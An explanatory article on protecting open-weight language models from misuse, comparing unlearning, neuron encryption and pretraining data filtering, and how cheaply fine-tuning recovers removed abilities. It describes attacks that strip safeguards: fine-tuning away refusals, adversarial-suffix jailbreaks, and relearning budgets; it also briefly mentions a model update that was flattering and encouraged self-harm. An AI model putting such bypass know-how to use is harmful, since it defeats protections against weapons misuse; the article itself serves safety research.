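# Unlearning or encryption: two ways to stop misuse of open language models, and how well each survives further training

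## Open language models, misuse and recovery by further training

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer cannot then stop people from using it to help with a cyberattack or with work on a dangerous pathogen, so researchers have looked for safeguards that can be built into the model itself. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from the model before publication, while encryption leaves the ability in the model but locks it so that only people with a key can use it. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it further, and much of the dispute over both methods is about how much training it takes to recover the removed or locked ability.

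### What the file contains

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that define this computation are the model's weights, or parameters, and the largest open models have trillions of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight from open-source models because developers who release only the weights usually withhold the training data and code, so users can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

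Many of the weights belong to neurons, the units of the model's feed-forward layers. In the simplest version, neuron *i* multiplies the incoming signal *x* by its incoming weights *wᵢ*, passes the result through a simple function σ, and uses the answer to scale its outgoing weights *vᵢ*. The layer adds up the contributions:

output = Σᵢ σ(*wᵢ* · *x*) *vᵢ*

Pruning a neuron (deleting it or setting its weights to zero) removes one term from this sum. Encrypting its weights has the same effect for anyone who cannot decrypt them. But one neuron often serves several tasks. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) treat this as one of the two main design problems in *SECNEURON*, their proposal for encrypting neurons.

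In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text, each time raising the probability of the token that actually came next. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) brings together evidence that models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can use it for any purpose.

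### What publication takes away

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers, so it can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns, ban accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. A filter shipped with the weights is no substitute, because the user can leave it switched off.

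Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Licences do not reliably prevent misuse either. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence terms forbade.

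What remains under the developer's control is the content of the weights on the day of release.

### Refusing and lacking

Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, but this training doesn't remove the underlying ability. When AISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on cybersecurity tasks, the model occasionally refused, mainly in reverse engineering, but complied after the testers retried the same tasks a few times. Someone who holds the weights can remove refusals more thoroughly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training.

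If a model lacks an ability, rather than having it but being trained to refuse, clever prompts cannot draw it out. For example, Wang and colleagues note that a model that cannot write programs cannot write malicious ones, however the user phrases the request. Here, a model lacks an ability if it never learned the subject, if the developer has erased the subject from it, or if the relevant neurons are encrypted and the user does not have the key.

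The choice between unlearning and encryption concerns only models that lack a harmful ability, not those that refuse to use it. A refusing model still has the ability, so an attacker only needs to train away the refusal, whereas a missing ability has to be rebuilt. The two cases can look the same from the outside, because a wrong answer may come from ignorance or from knowledge that a late layer suppresses. A safeguard described as unlearning may therefore work more like refusal, and further training is one of the better ways to find out.

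### Removing the knowledge or locking it

Developers can remove dangerous knowledge before or after a model learns it. Data filtering leaves dangerous documents out of the pretraining data, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning changes a model that has already been trained, using a forget set, which covers the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, did something similar in October 2026, when it reduced the cyber-offensive ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that it did so by cutting hacking data. Unlike encryption, removal involves no key that could be stolen, but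 honest users, such as security staff and virologists, lose the knowledge too. Removal also doesn't change models that have already been released. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights were already public.

Locking is meant to prevent misuse while letting legitimate users keep the abilities they need. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the developer publishes one file with encrypted neurons and hands out keys by task. A user decrypts the permitted neurons and drops the others, which leaves a partially decrypted model. A hospital could then run medical diagnosis without code generation, and the developer could extend its permissions later by sending a few bytes of key material instead of a new model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes another lock, in which a secret key specifies how to rearrange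 some of the weights. The file runs as an ordinary public model unless the user has the key, which unlocks additional abilities. In both designs every downloader holds a copy of the dangerous ability in unusable form, so safety depends on whether the lock can be broken and whether the key-holders can be trusted.

### Three adversaries

A downloader without keys has the whole published file and can run, inspect and train it for as long as they like. Removal issues no keys, so this is the only adversary it faces. Tse and colleagues sort downloaders into four tiers, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools up to actors whose data, money and computing power are comparable to a developer's. But a professional team can strip out a safeguard and publish the result, and an ordinary user then only has to download it. A safeguard therefore needs to hold against the best-equipped downloader who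 is willing to publish the result.

Locking adds two more adversaries. One is the partly authorised user, who holds keys for some abilities and wants the rest, such as a hospital employee who also wants to use the code generator. This user starts with a model that already works well on the permitted tasks, and may pool keys with other users. Wang and colleagues designed their encryption to resist such pooling.

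An authorised user can leak the key or the decrypted weights, and the recipients then need no further training to use the locked ability. Wang and colleagues exclude the related case of colluding users who between them hold authorisation for every task, because they see it as a fault in the access policy, not the encryption. That exclusion is reasonable for a paper on cryptography, but a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous ability in locked form still has to consider collusion.

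### How to measure recovery

Relearning, which means recovering removed or locked knowledge by further training, requires data, training steps and compute. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed one batch of text. The number of steps times the batch size in tokens gives the total number of tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each weight the model uses to process it. The same attack on a model that uses a hundred times as many weights per token therefore takes about a hundred times as much compute.

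The number of fine-tuning steps can be misleading on its own. Casper and colleagues observe that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be harder for an attacker, but they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

An attacker's training budget also has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose a model scored 70% on a test, a safeguard lowered the score to 30%, and an attacker's fine-tuning raises it to 50%, recovering half of the loss. To interpret that recovery, experimenters fine-tune a second model that never had the knowledge, using the same data and number of steps. If the second model stays near 30%, the first still had the knowledge in its weights, and the training uncovered it. If both improve at a similar rate, the attacker is teaching the subject from scratch, and the removal was about as complete as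 it can be. For a locked model, the natural baseline is a copy whose missing neurons start out blank.

The content of the training data matters as much as its quantity. Training on texts that contain the answers to the test questions will raise any model's score, even if the model has no knowledge to recover. A cleaner design is to train on some facts and test on others.

### What the tests measure

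The usual test of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest should score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions and 42.9% on the cybersecurity questions, so by this formula it knew roughly 54% and 24% of the answers. Because the cybersecurity score starts much closer to the guessing level, a loss of knowledge or its recovery is harder to detect there.

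A ruined model will score 25% too, so that score alone doesn't prove that only the targeted knowledge was removed. Researchers therefore also report the model's score on a test of general knowledge, most often MMLU, a large set of exam questions across many subjects.

WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge indirectly, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues instead asked about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and used them to check the public ones. Two models had similar accuracy on both sets, before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions track the sensitive ones. The scores are weaker evidence about real misuse. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge it would need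 to help, but they do not take a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. Even a low score is less reassuring if the model can look things up. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them when it received documents containing the answers.

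Studies of locked models often measure capability differently. Wang and colleagues treat it as performance in generating next tokens. A simple measure is next-token accuracy, the share of places in a text where the model's first guess matches the actual token. It works for any task that has sample texts and requires no exam. A score of 25% does not indicate guessing, as it would on a four-choice exam, because a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens is almost always wrong. But a model can get many tokens right in a field it knows nothing about, because grammar and common words are predictable. A model that predicts ordinary program code well may also still be unable to carry out an attack.

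### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best open-weight models now trail the best public closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores both on a common index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. For Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

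In cybersecurity the lag is somewhat longer, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Open models' absolute capability is still high. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. British and American government testers ran the older Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without active defenders, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

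For models at this level, testing only the released file is not enough, because anyone who downloads it can train it further. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it deliberately fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model for which anyone had reported such tests before release, although in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, AISI had called them a crucial step.

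In their framework for Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues now say that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the worst case, meaning what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. By that standard, a model's refusals offer very little protection, and the value of removing or locking an ability depends on how hard it would be for an attacker to restore it.

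## The case for removing knowledge from a trained model

After publishing an unlearned model, the developer has no secret to guard. Everyone downloads the same file, and the model runs on ordinary software. Unlearning also protects against users who find ways around a model's refusals. Li and colleagues tested this on Yi-34B, an open chat model, with an automated attack that adds a string of nonsense to a question and keeps adjusting it until the model answers. On two sample questions, the attack got past the original model's refusals within 50 search steps. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one graphics processor. Two questions is a very small sample, but the researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned models' internal activations, and these did only slightly better than chance.

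Unlearning also works on a model that already exists. A company that builds on someone else's open model had no say in its pretraining data, but it can still apply unlearning without the original training documents. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers from PubMed, a biomedical database, as the forget set. They did not train on the test questions, although the question writers had drawn on the same papers.

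Supporters also argue that unlearning takes little computation. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B with eight updates on a single H100 processor. Their settings imply roughly 35 million tokens of text, some of it processed more than once, whereas pretraining takes trillions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, timed older methods on models with one to three billion parameters at 10 to 37 minutes per run. One run is rarely enough, however. Because the training loss was a poor guide to the final result, they needed up to seven attempts to find good settings, then about six more when they changed the model or dataset. Averaging the weights of several runs made this search 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient. Even a dozen attempts take far less computation than training a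 new model.

### Raising the loss on the forget set

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the second rises if the model changes on the retain set, and α sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

Training normally lowers the loss −log π(*x*), where π(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to a text *x*. Gradient ascent, which researchers were using on language models by 2023, instead raises this loss on the forget set, so its forget term is the average of log π(*x*) over that set. A method called gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent.

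But log π(*x*) has no lower limit, so the optimiser can always improve its objective by making a forgotten text even less likely. According to *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025), this often leads to exploding gradients and the collapse of the whole model. Making one word unlikely also doesn't remove the model's knowledge, since the lost probability may just move to a close synonym, for example from "smallpox" to "variola" (*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, 2026).

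McKinney and colleagues measured both kinds of failure on TOFU, a test in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Because the authors are fictional, experimenters can compare the result with a model that never learned those facts. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, the model trained with gradient difference scored 0.07 for general usefulness, against 0.61 for the comparison model. The model trained with plain gradient ascent scored 0.63 but forgot too little. Its answers about the authors it was supposed to forget still overlapped with the true answers much more than the comparison model's did.

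Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from 2024, limits the damage by comparing the model with its original version. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its forget term as

L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)))

Here π₀ is the original model's probability, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As a text becomes much less likely than it was under the original model, σ approaches 1 and the term approaches zero, so making the text even less likely barely changes the term. On the easier version of TOFU, with 5% of the authors to forget, a simplified form called SimNPO kept a usefulness score of 0.51, compared with 0.44 for gradient ascent, and came much closer to the comparison model's behaviour.

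### Disrupting internal activations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers, or vector. RMU picks one layer and uses these two terms:

L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖h(*t*) − *c* · **u**‖²

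L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖h(*t*) − h₀(*t*)‖²

In these formulas, h(*t*) is the vector for token *t* in the model under training, and h₀(*t*) is the vector for the same token in the original model. The developer picks a random direction **u** of length 1 at the start and keeps it fixed, and *c* sets the length of the target vector *c***u**. On dangerous text, training pushes every token's vector towards this same large, meaningless target. On harmless text, it holds the vectors where they were. Li and colleagues found that updating three layers for at most a few hundred training steps was enough.

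An earlier version of the method steered the model's activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the direction hardly mattered, and a random one worked as well. The method worked because it made the activations so large that later layers could not process them.

On a later release of the WMDP test, RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Random guessing would score 25%. Zephyr's score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. Yi-34B's biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, and its MMLU score fell by two points.

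It is less clear whether the knowledge is gone. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* attributes part of the effect to RMU filling the activations with junk, because removing a single direction from them restores much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge.

Later work also found RMU less precise than the first results suggested. When Xiao and colleagues used it to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.1% to 52.8%. Removing biology knowledge lowered it to 45.5%, a loss of about half the original score after correcting for guessing. Xiao and colleagues used a different model and different retain data from Li and colleagues, which may explain some of the gap, since Yang and colleagues found that settings transfer badly. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes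 the imprecision to RMU's random push, which is applied to the activations regardless of which features carry the dangerous knowledge.

A 2025 technique called Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) prevented most of this damage. It removes the dominant directions, which many kinds of text share, from each training update. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, RMU with CIR produced about as much forgetting as RMU alone but kept the MMLU score at 64.1% after cybersecurity unlearning and 63.7% after biology unlearning.

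### Making the model maximally uncertain

MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, goes back to the output probabilities but gives the training a definite target. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) trains the model to spread its prediction evenly over the whole vocabulary at every token of the forget set. If the vocabulary has *K* tokens and *P* is the model's prediction, the distance from an even spread *U* is

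KL(*P* ‖ *U*) = Σⱼ *P*(*j*) log(*P*(*j*) · *K*) = log *K* − H(*P*)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and H(*P*) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prediction. Since log *K* is fixed, reducing the divergence is the same as raising the entropy. The loss can't grow without limit as it does in gradient ascent. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it lies between 0 and about 10.4. Training also can't simply move the probability to a synonym, because any peak in the prediction raises the loss.

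The method has a weakness near its target. According to *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, the gradients fade as predictions approach an even spread, which slows the training and can make its later stages unstable. They don't reach zero, either. *BLADE* (2026) objects that the training keeps adjusting tokens that the model has already forgotten well enough, and so disturbs representations that other subjects share. Its replacement for the loss on each token is

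max(0, τ · log *K* − H(*P*))

where τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy reaches that fraction of its maximum, the loss is zero and the training leaves the token alone. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* narrows the target in another way, by flattening only the likeliest candidates for the next token. These few candidates largely determine what the model writes, so there is little reason to disturb the rest of the vocabulary.

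### Deleting neurons

*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) proposed selective pruning, a form of unlearning that removes parts of the network. The developer runs the forget set and the retain set through the model, ranks the neurons by how much more active they are on the forget set, and prunes the top-ranked ones. This requires no training, and a developer can use the same ranking to choose which neurons to encrypt. But pruning a neuron removes it from every task that uses it.

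Li and colleagues tested a related method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks individual weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. On Zephyr-7B it lowered the biology score by 13.5 points and MMLU by 17.4, so the model lost more general knowledge than dangerous knowledge. This is only indirect evidence of the damage pruning might do, since SSD targets single weights instead of whole neurons, and Li and colleagues had to adapt it from image classification.

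### Gauss-Newton unlearning

K-FADE, which McKinney and colleagues published in February 2026, builds the protection of the retain set into each update. Suppose a developer changes the weights by a small amount δ. The change in the model's predictions on the retain set, again measured by KL divergence, is then approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ*G*δ

The matrix *G*, called the Gauss-Newton matrix, records how strongly each combination of weight changes affects those predictions. If *g* is the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, the most forgetting for a given amount of disturbance comes from a step proportional to

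*G*⁻¹*g*

For example, suppose two weights affect the forget loss equally, but changing the first disturbs the retain set 100 times as much as changing the second. Gradient ascent would change both by the same amount. The Gauss-Newton step changes the first by a hundredth as much as the second, so it achieves the same forgetting with about one twenty-fifth of the disturbance.

*G* has a row and a column for every weight, so for a real model it is far too large to store. K-FADE uses an existing approximation, K-FAC, that treats each layer separately and describes it with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. K-FADE then only has to invert these smaller matrices to compute the step. McKinney and colleagues took four steps for biology and four for cybersecurity on Zephyr-7B, changed only the feed-forward weights in layers 3 to 6, and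 recalculated *G* each time. They compared the result with RMU and with ELM, a method that guides the model towards harmless, coherent answers on forget data.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Fluency (out of 10) | Change on ordinary instructions (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
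| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

The three methods are practically tied on forgetting, because the differences are smaller than the standard errors. K-FADE's advantage is in the last column, which compares each model's predictions with the original's on answers to 30,000 everyday instructions. K-FADE changed the predictions a little over half as much as RMU did.

On TOFU, a single step was enough. When 10% of the authors were to be forgotten, a statistical test could not distinguish K-FADE's preferences between true and false answers from those of the comparison model (*p* = 0.85), and K-FADE's usefulness score was 0.57, against 0.61 for the comparison model. The written answers were less convincing. When asked about one forgotten author's genre, a K-FADE model repeatedly gave the author's first name, while the comparison model gave a fluent wrong answer.

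### Reapplying the update after further training

McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that K-FADE is not an effective defence when attackers have the weights. Full fine-tuning for 200 steps of eight text passages each restored nearly all of the biology score. RMU and ELM also failed.

They also found a cheap way to restore the unlearning. Let θ stand for all the weights of a model. The developer saves the difference between the unlearned model and the original, then adds it to whatever model comes out of the fine-tuning:

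θ_restored = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

This takes one addition per weight and no new training. It lowered the biology score again even when the fine-tuning had used part of the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's or ELM's.

The saved update is useful to companies that let customers fine-tune a model by sending in training data but keep the weights themselves. Such a company can run the training, add the update and only then let the customer use the model. If the weights are published, an attacker can train the model on their own machine and has no reason to add the update afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model can benefit only before release, for instance by reapplying the update when it trains a new version.

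Li and colleagues designed RMU, their unlearning method, mainly for hosted models. For open models, they claim only that unlearning stops people from misusing the model as downloaded, and they concede that malicious actors could easily restore the knowledge. Unlearning still offers some protection against people who lack the skill to fine-tune a model, provided that nobody else publishes a restored copy.

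### Damage to useful knowledge

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a model can lose one completely with little effect on its average score. Li and colleagues therefore also looked at the subjects closest to the forget sets. Their results for Zephyr-7B below include LLMU, which is based on raising the forget loss, and SCRUB, which trains the model to differ from the original model on forget data and match it on retain data.

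| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% | 40.3% | 62.0% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 38.0% | 52.0% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 25.9% | 45.0% |

RMU was easily the best at removing dangerous knowledge while keeping the overall average score, but it reduced virology scores to the level of guessing. It also removed half of the model's knowledge of computer security, after correcting for guessing. Both subjects were tested with introductory exam questions, which Li and colleagues had wanted the model to still be able to answer. Scores fell much less in slightly more distant subjects, from 68.1% to 63.2% in college biology and by one point in college computer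 science. The larger Yi-34B showed the same pattern, with virology falling from 57.2% to 22.3% and computer security from 84% to 46%.

The damage depends on how much the wanted and unwanted subjects overlap. In a separate experiment on harmless subjects, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove economics from Zephyr-7B, and the model's econometrics score fell by only about four points. But removing international and professional law cut its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 37.0%.

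Exam scores also may not show damage that users would notice. McKinney and colleagues looked at the everyday instructions on which each model had changed most. The K-FADE model answered a question about how viruses enter cells with a string of broken words. The ELM model had trouble with programming and responded to simple C programs with irrelevant remarks. McKinney and colleagues consider a WMDP score no better than random guessing a poor measure of successful unlearning, and want researchers to pay more attention to what else the model has lost.

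With RMU, a retain set closely related to the forgotten material tended to teach the model that material again. Li and colleagues got better results with general Wikipedia text, although it gives the training little information for distinguishing virology from weapons research. K-FADE used a cybersecurity retain set alongside Wikipedia text, but only for the cybersecurity steps.

Developers can also limit the damage by choosing what to remove. Li and colleagues see biology as a better candidate than cybersecurity, because some dangerous biological knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, has little use in medicine or defence. Most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

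Some researchers need the knowledge that unlearning removes. One proposal is for the developer to keep the full model on its own servers and give access to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The developer could also publish the unlearned weights. It would have to check who the approved users are and what they intend to do, and those users could not run the full model on their own machines.

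## The case for filtering or isolating knowledge during pretraining

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that pretraining has already spread through the weights, and McKinney and colleagues could recover nearly all of it with 200 steps of fine-tuning. Filtering the pretraining data avoids that problem because the model never learns the material. Gradient routing, a more recent technique, trains the model on the sensitive documents but directs most of what it learns from them into a part of the network that the developer deletes before publication. If either technique works, an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than recover it. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences now available for open weights.

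### The Deep Ignorance models

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. The first stage of their filter searches each training document for key terms, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the collection, stay in without further checks. The rest go to a small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples to tell dangerous biology from text that merely mentions topics such as pathogens. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors.

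O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For their most strictly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A second model had the same pretraining data but a milder filter for the last 50 billion of its 550 billion training tokens, which included more instructional and specialist text. In that phase, the classifier kept about half of the documents that the word list alone would have removed.

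The unfiltered comparison model scored a little over 50% on the WMDP biology questions, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions of the test. One keeps the multiple-choice format but leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other never shows the options side by side, and compares the probability the model gives each answer separately. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains a model until its activations on dangerous text bear no relation to the original ones. The researchers saw no drop in the filtered models' scores on tests of common sense, reading comprehension or the MMLU subjects outside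 biology.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the WMDP biology documents, which match the test about as closely as an attacker could hope for. Each run went through the documents twice, for about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. Two runs changed all the weights, and two used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after pretraining.

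A second experiment is better evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models and not just suppressed. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which teaches no virology, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

The computing needed to undo filtering is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that recovering the lost performance takes roughly 305 million tokens of training, or about ten hours on an H200 processor, at a cost of $50. That is about one token for every 1,800 used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents might be even harder to assemble.

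The test also favours the filter, because the list of blocked terms came from the same documents that the WMDP question writers used. A developer trying to block real weapons knowledge has no such list of what matters. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another language model rewrite the forget set with incorrect biology and mixed the result into the final training phase. At best, this made the models slightly slower to learn the real material, and it often raised their scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology texts made the models more attuned to the subject, which helped them guess.

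### When the prompt contains the answer

Filtering limits what a model learns during pretraining, but the model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, because it disrupts the processing of dangerous text whatever its source. But no model withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstracts.

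How much this matters depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right abstract can usually read it without the model's help. The model therefore adds little when a user needs only plain facts. It could add more when a user needs to combine many documents, but these questions did not test that.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests from almost any of them. If so, filtering should work better for virology than for hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming.

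### How large the advantage is

Experiments on smaller models give conflicting results on how much harder it is to restore filtered knowledge than unlearned knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered one, while a model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 13 million. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, reversing the filtering of medical documents took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as reversing RMU. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar test on a model with one billion parameters and reversed the filtering with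 just 100,000 tokens of medical papers.

These three studies measure how much training a model needs before it predicts new text from the removed field as well as an unfiltered model does. This is easier than answering exam questions, because a model can improve its predictions of medical papers partly by learning how such papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the attacker's most efficient learning rate. The figure of 100,000 tokens therefore doesn't contradict the 305 million in Deep Ignorance, but it does show how much the estimate depends on the measure used.

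Filtering can work better on individual tokens than on whole documents. A mostly harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences, and a document filter has to keep or drop all of it. Rathi and Radford use a classifier to find medical tokens, replace them with a blank marker, and don't train the model to predict them. Their largest token-filtered model was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent was about one 30th. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing the unlearning method RMU. The token-filtered model was also easy to train to refuse medical questions. After that training, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered ordinary requests, while the document-filtered model refused many ordinary requests too.

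Glarou and Jaggi add active suppression to filtering. After every 50 normal training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here the normal training between ascent steps repairs the general damage. At one billion parameters, the model had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the filtered model multiplied the requirement by only 1.5. The benefit of suppression grew with model size, from a factor of three at 113 million parameters to about 20 at one billion. The barrier is still low, because 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model read in pretraining, and every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested failed within their attack budget.

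Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern outside language, in models that predict protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. Restoring the largest model's general performance on viral sequences cost $47 to $79 in computing time. Public databases contain the missing sequences, so an attacker would not face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues rely on.

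### Gradient routing

Filtering depends on labeling documents accurately. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of the Deep Ignorance classifier at 44% when it catches 98% of the dangerous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. A less strict filter keeps more useful text but also lets through more dangerous text, which the model then learns from.

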